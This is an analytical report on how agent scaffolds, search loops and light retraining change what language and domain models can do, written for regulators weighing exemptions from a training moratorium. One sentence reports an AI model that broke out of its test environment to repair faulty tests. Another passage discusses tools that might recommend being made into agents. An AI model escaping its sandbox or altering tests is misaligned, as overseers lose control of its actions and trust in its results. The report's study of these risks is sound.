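METR compared the task horizons by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the results and repeating the calculation on each. Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex did so in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably the better scaffold for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had earlier tried the companies' scaffolds on a few other models and seen no major improvement.

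METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex gain little in these tests because people mostly use them interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. However, 50 tasks are too few to rule out larger effects. The biggest gap, MiniMax's 8 points, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18.

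Token use differed far more. For each task it solved, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) in Goose and 1.1 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. Some of the difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models in three scaffolds on 642 software repairs. The choice of task explained 31.7% of the variation in the results, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation from run to run.

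The share of variation explained by the scaffold can be small even when its effect is large, so the figure of 0.29% does not by itself show that the scaffold hardly matters. Suppose half the runs use a scaffold that solves 84% of tasks and half use one that solves 56%, the figures for Opus 4.7 on GAIA. The overall success rate is 70%, so the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each scaffold is 14 points from the average, so the difference between them contributes 0.14² = 0.0196 to that variance. A gap of 28 points would therefore explain only about 9% of the variation.

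The scores from the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how far apart each study found a model's best and worst scaffolds, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Smallest gap for any model | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace, GAIA, runs with the fault removed | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 3 | 28 |
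| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 models, 4 to 5 scaffolds each | 6 | 27 |
| PolyWorkBench | 8 models, 4 scaffolds | 1 | 23 |
| Yao and colleagues, general tasks | 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 5 | 39 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 2 | 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 1 | 8 |

The smallest score gaps between scaffolds are similar across the studies, but the largest differ. Every study that tested at least five models found at least one whose score depended heavily on its scaffold. The studies that found only small gaps tested two or three models, so they may not have included such a model.

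The scaffold's effect also depends on how difficult the tasks are. A scaffold can't add much to the score of a model that already solves nearly everything, and the models in Dan and colleagues' study solved 84% to 98% of the tasks. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in PI and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 still varied little.

Some of the large gaps come from ordinary defects. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes freezes the run. This happened in 34 runs across two of Li and colleagues' three task sets. In one run, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, but the script it gave the image editor had no command to quit. The editor waited for more input until the 40 minutes ran out. Kimi K3 made the same mistake under openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported it. The model then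 worked out the cause, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it and passed.

This defect affected GPT-6 Astra less because the model usually set its own time limits. Kimi had a different problem with OpenHands. It kept sending an incomplete edit command, and OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures.

Testers who look for defects in the test setup will find smaller gaps between scaffolds. METR read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds. It found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, and it re-scored those runs. Dan and colleagues had to repair some test environments before two of their scaffolds would install. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds largely the same instructions and advice on method, which removed one of the usual differences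 between scaffolds.

Training may also fit a model to one scaffold. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training inside a scaffold raised the same model's score by 0.6 points in its maker's own scaffold and 22.6 points in Codex. Perhaps earlier training had already fitted the model to its maker's scaffold much more than to Codex. But a company's own scaffold is not always the best for its model. GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score in Codex on any of Li and colleagues' three task sets, and Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on only two.

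A token budget can create or hide a score gap between scaffolds. Across all of Vats and Golev's tasks, including failures, Qwen used an average of about 14,000 tokens per task in Goose and 570,000 in OpenCode. A limit of 100,000 tokens per task would probably have cut off many of the OpenCode runs and left most of the Goose runs unaffected. To check for this effect, METR quadrupled Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

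Averages over several models can hide large effects on individual models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra average 53% in OpenHands and 45% in PI, but Claude scored 27 points lower in PI while GPT scored 11 points higher. In Yao and colleagues' study, the five best scaffolds are within one point of each other when averaged over all the models, but Kimi K3 scored 60.0 on the general tasks in one of them and 69.5 in another.

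These differences make it hard to say whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more when the models are of similar ability. They cite a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software repairs in a scaffold built for that work and 34% in a general-purpose one. Dan and colleagues, however, found that the model accounted for nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold did.

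Both results depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The scaffold will look more important the more alike the models are, while comparing three sound scaffolds will make the model look more important. A regulator does not need to decide which matters more, because an exemption concerns what one model can do in the best scaffold someone could readily build for it.

### Do weaker models depend more on the scaffold?

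Many domain models would be weak agents. If weak agents depend more on the scaffold than strong ones do, a low score from a single scaffold is least reliable for the models most likely to apply for an exemption.

Yao and colleagues measured how much each model's average score varied across the seven scaffolds, and found that weaker models tended to vary more. The rank correlation between model strength and variation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every weaker model varied more than every stronger one. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation was still −0.67. But strong models also varied in how often they finished a task completely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, that rate varied by 9 points across the scaffolds.

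The most striking result is in *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which presents a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. One of these, gemma4:e2b, scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other scaffolds. In the other scaffolds, 53 of the smallest model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes, and 31 of the 54 scored zero.

Mingbird checks whether the files the task asked for exist and blocks the model from finishing if they don't. In a separate experiment, Wang and Huang switched off five of its six checks of this kind, and the score fell by 0.152. The comparison may favour Mingbird, because they wrote both the scaffold and the tasks. Even so, a run that stops after two minutes with no output is a poor measure of what a model can do.

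Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs removed, this was true of Anthropic's three models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones:

| Model, from least to most capable | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
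| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

PolyWorkBench also goes against the simple rule. Its highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, varied more between scaffolds than any other.

One explanation that fits both sides is that a scaffold matters most when a task is just within a model's reach. Opus 4.7 could answer most of the easier questions in any scaffold, so a better one could add little. On the harder questions, it had room to improve and enough ability to use the help. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between two and six of the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in each of four scaffolds. The gap between its scores was small because nearly all the tasks were too hard for it, whichever scaffold it used.

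A regulator therefore can't take consistently low scores as proof that no scaffold would help. If a domain model fails every task in three scaffolds, the tasks might be too hard for it, as they were for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or it might be like gemma4:e2b, which did badly in three scaffolds and well in a fourth designed for models of its size. The tester could check how the failed runs ended. If the model used its full budget and made sensible attempts, the tasks are probably too hard. If the runs stopped after two minutes, the tester should change the scaffold and try again.

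### What carries over to a domain model

All of these studies tested general language models, which could read the instructions, call a tool by writing text and understand an error message. Li and colleagues examined 192 points where something went wrong in a run and the model could have responded, and in 180 of them the model started the repair itself. A protein predictor or a weather model can do none of this, so it would not produce even a first action with ReAct or Triframe. A developer could write a scaffold that searches through such a model's predictions, but then the scaffold would be choosing the actions.

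The sizes of the gaps are therefore a poor guide to models that don't use language. A regulator should not expect a weather model to gain 28 points from a better loop, or be reassured by METR's finding that its own scaffolds do about as well as Claude Code and Codex. That finding comes from models that can handle many text interfaces. A domain model may have been trained on only one kind of input and could do much worse with any other.

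The results should apply more directly to a domain model that reads text and calls tools, such as a language model retrained for medicine. The size of the scaffold's effect may still depend on the field. Kimi K3 scored 24.8 points higher in openJiuwen than in PI on 19 life-science tasks, but 2.3 points lower on 18 tasks in computing and mathematics. Li and colleagues ran each task only once, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that comparing scaffolds on programming tasks could miss a large effect in medicine.

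Defects in the scaffold could ruin the test of any system that runs in a loop. If a theorem prover sends a step to its proof checker and the checker never replies, a prover with no time limit waits until the test ends and scores zero, as Kimi K3 did with the image editor. The budget also affects these systems' scores, since a prover allowed ten thousand calls to its checker will find proofs that it would miss with a hundred.

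A low score helps a developer get an exemption, so the developer would have reason to recommend the scaffold in which its model does worst. The regulator should therefore choose the scaffolds, test the model in several and use the highest score, even though the highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates what the model can do.

Even testing a model in several scaffolds may underestimate what it can do. Suppose the rules denied an exemption to any model that could solve at least half of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 30% in PI, 35% in DeepSeek Harness, 41% in openJiuwen, 49% in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands. A regulator who picked three of these five scaffolds at random would have a 40% chance of leaving out OpenHands and granting the exemption.

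## Can a scaffold make an agent out of a model that only predicts?

The scaffolds in the last section ran language models, which proposed the actions themselves. With a model that only predicts, something else has to propose them. If the model can predict what follows from an action, a short program can use it to predict the results of many possible actions, carry out the one with the best predicted result, and repeat.

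### The loop

Take a model that predicts the temperature in a greenhouse an hour from now, given the present temperature and the settings of the heater and vents. Nobody would call it an agent, but a programmer could run the greenhouse with it:

1. The program reads the thermometer and looks up the target, say 20°C.
2. It lists possible plans, each with heater and vent settings for the next three hours.
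3. It runs the model on each plan and records the predicted temperatures.
4. It picks the plan whose predictions are closest to the target.
5. It applies the first hour's settings and ignores the rest of the plan.
6. An hour later, it reads the thermometer again and goes back to step 2.

Engineers call this model-predictive control. Replanning every hour keeps mistakes from piling up, because each round starts from the real temperature.

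The search takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many plans. Three heater settings and three vent positions give nine choices an hour, which makes 729 plans for three hours and about 8 × 10^22 for a full day. Search programs therefore look only a few steps ahead, or sample some plans and concentrate on the promising ones.

The program contains the target and chooses the actions. Someone who changes the target from 20 to 5 gives the system a new goal without changing the model. But every goal the system can have is a temperature in one greenhouse, because the model predicts nothing else. The loop lets a predictor act without supervision, but the system's goals are still limited to the outcomes the model predicts and the actions it accepts as input.

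An ordinary weather model doesn't accept any actions, so a scaffold has nothing to search over. With a protein predictor, the choice of sequence can serve as the action. A program can change one amino acid at a time and keep the changes that bring the predicted shape closer to the desired one. This produces designs, but nothing happens outside the computer until someone makes the protein. At the other extreme, a language model can predict something about almost any action a person can describe.

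### V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built such a loop around a video model from Meta. They first trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The network learned to predict hidden parts of each clip, as a set of numbers summarising the hidden part rather than as pixels. The trained model could predict how a scene would continue, but it had no input for a robot's possible actions.

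They then froze that network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The clips included failures as well as successes, and nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had worked. The second network takes the current camera image, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the summary of the next image.

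This second stage takes little compute. Sixty-two hours at four frames a second is about 890,000 frames, and the model divides each frame into 256 patches. One pass through them takes roughly 10^18 FLOP, so even a thousand passes would take about 10^21, a hundredth of the MIRI draft's cap on post-training. The first stage took the equivalent of about seven years on one A100 chip, which probably puts it in the band where the draft requires inspectors' approval. The draft's thresholds would therefore cover the training that taught the model about video but not the much smaller amount of training that made it usable for planning.

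To set a goal, the researchers gave the robot a photograph of the result they wanted. The program then scored each proposed movement *a* by:

distance(*a*) = ‖ P(*a*, *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal ‖

Here *z* is the summary of what the camera sees now, *s* is the gripper's position, P is the predicted summary after the movement, and *z*_goal is the summary of the photograph. The bars mean adding up the differences between the two sets of numbers. In one comparison, the program tried 800 movements in each of ten rounds, drawing each new set close to the best of the previous one. The resulting 8,000 predictions for each real movement took 16 seconds.

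The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations. In one laboratory, they also ran the same kind of search using Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to the arm.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with search | Octo | Cosmos with search (one laboratory) |
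|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | Not reported |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | Not reported |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% | 0% |

The Cosmos column shows that the search is of little use without a good predictor, though the comparison isn't quite even because Cosmos also got less search. It took four minutes per movement with only 80 candidates in each round.

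People still did an important part of the planning. For the last two tasks they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program worked towards each photograph in turn, on a fixed schedule of four, ten and four movements, and in the timed comparison it looked only one movement ahead. Assran and colleagues say that picking up and placing an object without intermediate photographs would need longer plans, which are hard because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

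The combined system acts in a loop to recreate whatever scene someone photographs, including scenes with objects it has never handled. It is still narrow by the working definition, because every goal is an arrangement of objects within reach of one arm. A regulator who tested only the video model would have seen no actions.

### What search adds to a game network

In games, search can make a large difference to what a network can do, even though its weights stay the same. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, uses a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its search follows promising moves and replies to a new position, gets the network's estimate for it, and updates the scores of the moves that led there. After many repetitions, it favours the move it has explored most. The programmers supplied the rules of Go, so the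 network evaluates positions without having to predict them. In V-JEPA 2, by contrast, the network predicts the scene, and the prediction is scored by a simple measure of its distance from the goal.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated the program with and without search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search it reached 5,185, far above the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

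However, a very simple loop can be enough to make an agent out of a predictor. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the chance of winning after a given chess move. A short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without considering any of the opponent's possible replies. The network had learned from 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that does search, so its weights already captured some of the benefit of searching.

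In both games, the scaffold made the system stronger without making it broader. AlphaGo Zero with a perfect search would still only play Go.

### A language model that calls domain models

The other way to build an agent around a predictor is to have a language model make the decisions and call the predictor as needed. The language model is then the *controller*, the part of a combined system that decides what to do next. In the greenhouse, the controller was a search program.

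*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example. The aim was to find nanobodies (small, simple antibodies) that attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One language-model agent acted as the lead scientist, others as specialists such as an immunologist, and another as a critic who looked for errors. The agents held meetings, chose their methods and wrote the code.

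The commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, allows a fairly clear division of the work:

| Part of the system | What it did |
|---|---|
| Human researchers | Gave high-level guidance, and made and tested the proteins; they wrote about 1% of the text |
| Language-model agents | Decided to modify known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones, chose the protein tools, and combined their results into one score |
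| ESM, a protein language model | Rated how plausible each mutation was |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | Predicted how the altered nanobody and the virus's spike protein would fit together |
| Rosetta, a molecular modelling program | Refined the structures and estimated how strongly they would bind |

It is less clear who chose the problem. James Zou, one of the senior researchers, says in IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery* that the agents "decide what problem to solve". But Stanford University (2025) says Zou's team assigned them the task. Probably the researchers chose the virus and the agents chose the smaller problems within that task.

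The agents designed 92 nanobodies in a few days. More than 90% were soluble when the researchers made them in bacteria, so the mutations had not ruined them. One gained the ability to bind the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and another gained the ability to bind JN.1, which its unmodified parent did not bind. Binding doesn't show that a nanobody stops an infection, and Kim and colleagues list neutralisation, safety and behaviour in the body among the things still to test.

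The protein tools scored what they received and made no decisions, much like the greenhouse model. The language models made the open-ended choices, many of them while designing the pipeline. Once the code existed, a fixed script could probably have repeated the cycle of mutating, scoring and selecting on another nanobody without a language model. An inspector who arrived in the second week might therefore find a narrow program, even though the system had been a general agent in the first week.

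### Which part supplies the agency?

A tester can investigate this by swapping the parts. The controller is either a language model or a fixed script, and the predictor is either the domain model or a crude substitute, such as a table of how often each amino acid appears at each position in known nanobodies. The tester then runs all four combinations on the same tasks. The Virtual Lab would suit such a test because, according to a public review on PREreview, users can swap both its language models and its protein tools.

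The numbers below are invented counts of tasks completed out of 100. The "unlike jobs" are varied tasks such as ordering supplies or repairing a program.

| Invented results | Language model + domain model | Language model + substitute | Script + domain model | Script + substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, protein design | 70 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| Model A, unlike jobs | 52 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, unlike jobs | 60 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

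In protein design, Model A adds 40 tasks to the score with either controller (70 − 30 and 55 − 15), and the language model adds 15 with either predictor. Most of the skill therefore comes from the domain model.

On the unlike jobs, Model A adds one task at most, while the language model adds about 50. An applicant would want this result, because the breadth comes almost entirely from a controller that someone else trained. But with 100 tasks in each combination, chance alone can easily shift the difference by up to about 14 tasks, so the result doesn't prove that Model A adds nothing. The tester would need several hundred tasks in each combination to rule out a modest contribution.

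Model B should worry a regulator. Adding it to the language model makes 30 more dissimilar tasks possible, and adding it to a script with no general ability of its own makes 20 more possible. A model that had learned only about proteins should not be able to add such a range of tasks.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess ratings are a real example of this kind of comparison, with search as the controller. Both networks come from programs that learned by playing against themselves, and the search examined 400 continuations per move.

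| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's network and 566 to Leela's. Leela's stronger network may gain less because it has already learned some of the look-ahead that search provides. That would fit what Jenner and colleagues found inside Leela.

Larchenko and colleagues tested two of the four combinations on their household robot. They ran the same 14 chores with GPT-6 Astra in control and with their household model in control, and the household model did far worse. A full comparison would also need Astra using the household model as a tool, and a script that uses neither model.

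### When the parts depend on each other

Now suppose the complete system finishes 60 tasks and the other three combinations finish none. Removing either the domain model or the language model reduces the total by 60. The two contributions therefore add up to 120, twice what the system achieved, so the credit can't be sensibly divided. V-JEPA 2 is close to this case, because its search would move the arm at random without the predictor, and the predictor can't move the arm without the search.

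A bad connection can cause zeros here too. If the controller can't read the substitute's scores, the domain model will look indispensable. Conversely, a language model that already knows a lot about proteins may ignore a poor substitute and manage by itself, which makes the domain model look less useful than it would be to a weaker controller.

Training can give a model abilities that remain when its scaffold is removed or replaced. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the moves its search had chosen. When Silver and colleagues switched the search off for a match, the network still used what it had learned from millions of searched positions. Its rating of 3,055 without search therefore does not show how well a network trained without search would play.

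Calling part of a system a "script" can also hide what it contributes. The people who chose V-JEPA 2's three photographs had worked out that the robot must hold the cup before it can move it. A tester who counted the schedule of photographs as a trivial script would credit the network with that reasoning. It helps to run several scripts of different sophistication and publish the result of every combination, since a single figure for the domain model's "share" would hide all of these problems.

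### The argument over tool AI

People argued about separating prediction from action long before these systems existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

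Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. As he defined them, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise a chosen quantity, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal with a machine that must prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If it only displays its plans, a person can reject the first. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI that worked this way could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He argued that programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution.

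In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern replied that people would choose agents anyway. Part of his argument is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, the system can become at most twice as fast while the human stays involved. He also points to chess played by teams of people and computers. Early on, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of mistakes by their human members.

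Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A model that can choose which data to study, and how long to think about a hard case, will learn more than one that takes whatever it receives. The first AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, because an agent can decline to act and so can do whatever a tool does. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

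Ruoss and colleagues trained a network purely to predict, and it played chess at grandmaster level, which suggests that tools can be very capable. But its training data came from an engine that searches, and it still played worse than Leela with search. Drexler disputes the economic prediction and, according to Gwern's own summary, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency.

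The tool itself might also recommend being made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for a goal would use the owner's best resources, and a very capable AI is one of them, so the plan might be to let the AI act. This requires a planner that can represent plans about itself. V-JEPA 2 compares camera images and cannot represent such a plan, so the argument applies mainly to general models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, claims that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. That claim also applies mainly to general models. Its examples are language models from OpenAI, including one that broke out of its test environment to repair faulty tests.

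Karnofsky is right about how a developer can run a system, and Gwern is right about what other people will want to do with it. The separation that Karnofsky relied on also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. If a program already calculates the best heater setting and shows it to the gardener, someone can make it an agent by connecting its output to the heater. "Tool" therefore describes only the system's current setup, which might change while an exemption is still in force.

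### What should the exemption cover?

Developers would generally prefer a ruling on the model alone, since its weights stay the same whatever software others later build around it. It also seems unfair to refuse a protein model an exemption because a stranger might connect it to a language model. But a rule that exempts any model that can't act on its own would also exempt large language models, because they need a scaffold to act.

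If the regulator rules on the model together with a declared scaffold, the tester has a definite system to run. Aguirre's proposals seem to need this kind of ruling. *Keep the Future Human* recommends composite systems that people can monitor, in which no part comes close to human-level general intelligence, although the whole may be highly general and capable. A regulator who tested only the parts would miss the generality of the whole. But a company can make customers use the declared scaffold only while it runs the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can quickly replace the scaffold.

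Some would go further and judge the model by any system that someone could build it into. This standard comes closest to the actual danger. *LLMs as a planning overhang* supports looking ahead in this way, since it argues that good planning tools may do little harm now but would speed things up once agents arrive. The post also suggests that it might be better to hasten agents and slow the tools down, which no drafter of a moratorium would accept. Taken literally, though, the standard would exempt nothing, because a language-model agent can call almost any software as a tool, from ESM and AlphaFold to a calculator.

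The regulator can use the broad standard if it tests what the model adds to the agent. In the invented results, the agent completed nearly as many different kinds of job with a table of amino acids as with Model A, so refusing Model A an exemption would do almost nothing to limit open-ended agency. The moratorium would have to control the language model instead, which is hard because a ban on new training does not remove the language models people already have. A model that adds no breadth can still make an agent more dangerous in one field, as with Aguirre's expert virology system, so the regulator would need a separate test for that danger.

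What the regulator should test probably depends on who will hold the weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the regulator can reasonably test it with the declared scaffold, as long as a new scaffold requires a new ruling. If the weights will be published, the test should include whatever others could add with modest effort, and V-JEPA 2 suggests that this should cover further training as well as software. Meta's researchers needed 62 hours of existing robot video and a small training run before their predictor could plan, and a competent robotics laboratory could do much the same.

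## What if the domain model was built on a language model?

Many domain models are general language models that a developer has trained further in one field. The starting model can already read instructions, and can often write code and call tools. If the domain model scores low on an agent test, the specialised training may have destroyed those abilities, or they may still be in the weights, where a little more training could bring them back.

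Developers build on language models partly because doing so reduces the data they need from the field. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a chemistry model that could predict the product of a reaction 70% of the time after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, an earlier network built only for this task, reached 64.1% after nearly 480,000 examples. When Narayanan, Bou and colleagues retrained it on their own set of about 60,000, its accuracy never exceeded 30%.

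### Three domain models and what they kept

Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, describe a family of models for drug development from Google. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a theorem prover from the Chinese company Meituan. Like ether0, these models started as general language models:

| Model | Base model | Parameters | Specialised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma | Gemma-2, from Google | 2, 9 or 27 billion | About 7 million questions and answers from 66 tasks, such as whether a molecule can enter the brain |
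| ether0 | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 24 billion | 640,730 problems in 375 tasks, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | An early version of Meituan's general model | 560 billion, with about 27 billion in use at a time | Repeated rounds of writing proofs and correcting them with a proof checker, mixed with general data |

TxGemma comes in two versions. The developers trained TxGemma-Predict only on drug data, while 70% of TxGemma-Chat's training data was general conversation and instructions. They compared the largest models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Gemma-2 scored 75.4%, TxGemma-Chat 73.9% and TxGemma-Predict 53.6%. TxGemma-Predict can still hold a conversation, but it does worse when a prompt departs from the expected format. TxGemma-Chat kept more of the general abilities but was typically about 11%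 worse than TxGemma-Predict on the drug tasks. MMLU scores are weak evidence about agency, because the exam doesn't test whether a model can write a program or call a tool.

Each version was trained on 67 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the largest model took about 10^22 FLOP. That is about a tenth of what the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

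ether0 seems to have lost more. It learned mostly by trial and error, with a program marking its answers. Narayanan and colleagues report that this removed the base model's general ability to follow instructions and chat, including over several turns. The base model could also call tools. ether0's training never involved tool calls, and its developers leave combining the two skills to future work.

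Meituan tried to avoid such losses by mixing in examples of conversation, coding, web search and tool use. It claims that the prover is about as good at ordinary reasoning as the company's general model. The prover also learned to call a proof checker and respond to its errors. Newer provers include Leanstral 1.5 from July 2026, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists.

The chemistry model ether0 may be unable to follow an instruction to order supplies, while Meituan's mathematics prover may be a general agent that is also very good at proofs. A regulator who looked only at their fields would consider both models narrow.

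### Has the ability gone, or is it hidden?

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy at one moment cannot show whether training has erased knowledge or only hidden it. A single agent test cannot show this either.

Specialised training lowers general scores. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary medical training cut a model's average on general benchmarks from 86.1 to 81.3, and that training a model to use tools cut its average from 81.1 to 74.8. TxGemma-Predict's fall of 22 points on MMLU is much larger. The testers counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable as its answer, so it couldn't lose marks by answering in the wrong form. That makes a real loss of knowledge more plausible, though the unfamiliar style of question may still have lowered its score. None of these comparisons included an attempt to restore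 the old ability.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) did include one. The researchers taught a model one task and then another, and its accuracy on the first task collapsed within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost what it knew about the other half, it should have scored close to zero. It recovered nearly all its accuracy when they retrained it early in the second task, and 96% when they retrained it at the end.

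This is good evidence that knowledge can survive a collapse in test scores. But it comes from a simple, controlled setting, and the researchers had half of the original training data. Agency also requires more than factual knowledge, so a model may retain facts about what a tool does without being able to decide when to use it.

### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

The theorem prover Goedel-Prover-V2 is a closer match to the regulator's problem. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that the prover solved 86 problems from a set based on a university competition, 39 more than the previous best open model.

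Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* that the same training had almost eliminated the prover's ability to call tools. They measured this with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model must choose a function, such as a weather lookup, and fill in the details. They then trained the prover on 100 records of theorem proving with a search tool. In each record, the model searches in plain English for a useful theorem, reads the results and writes a proof.

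| Test | Qwen3-32B | Prover | Prover after 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the right function correctly | 89.4% | 4.6% | 83.8% |
| Makes no call when no function fits | 80.0% | 95.8% | 21.7% |
| Proves undergraduate theorems within 32 attempts | 13.4% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

The 100 records contained only mathematics, yet training on them restored the prover's ability to call functions for weather, databases and files. Training on 1,000 or 18,000 records didn't improve function calling further. The prover also got better at proofs, so it didn't lose its specialism. Training on the 100 records took at most about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, well under 1% of the compute used for TxGemma's specialised training.

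Chung and colleagues conclude that the specialised training had suppressed the ability without destroying it. They argue that if the ability had been erased, recovery should have needed much more data and should not have spread from theorem search to unrelated tools. This is probably right, but they did not train a model that had never been able to call tools on the same records for comparison. The benchmark was also more similar to the training than they suggest. They stress that the two use different formats, XML and JSON, but their sample prompt tells the model to write each call in JSON inside XML tags.

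The figure of 100 also understates the work. To make the records, the researchers had Qwen3-32B use the search tool on about 250,000 problems, and the prover then rewrote the final proofs. They kept the roughly 18,000 records with a correct proof that used a theorem from the search, and chose the 100 from the best of these. The prover was built on Qwen3-32B, so it was learning from its base model's tool calls, which may have made the records unusually easy to learn from. Anyone who can download both models could repeat this.

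Blending the weights of the prover and its base model was quicker but worked less well. As the base model's share increased, tool use returned but the proofs got worse.

The recovery was also incomplete. The untrained prover did well at avoiding unnecessary calls because it hardly made any calls. After training on the 100 records, it called a tool in most cases where no tool was useful, probably because every record had included a search. The benchmark's main scores cover only single turns, in which the model makes all its calls in one reply. They do not show whether the prover could spend a day repairing a website, which is closer to open-ended agency.

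### LIMI: agent training with 78 examples

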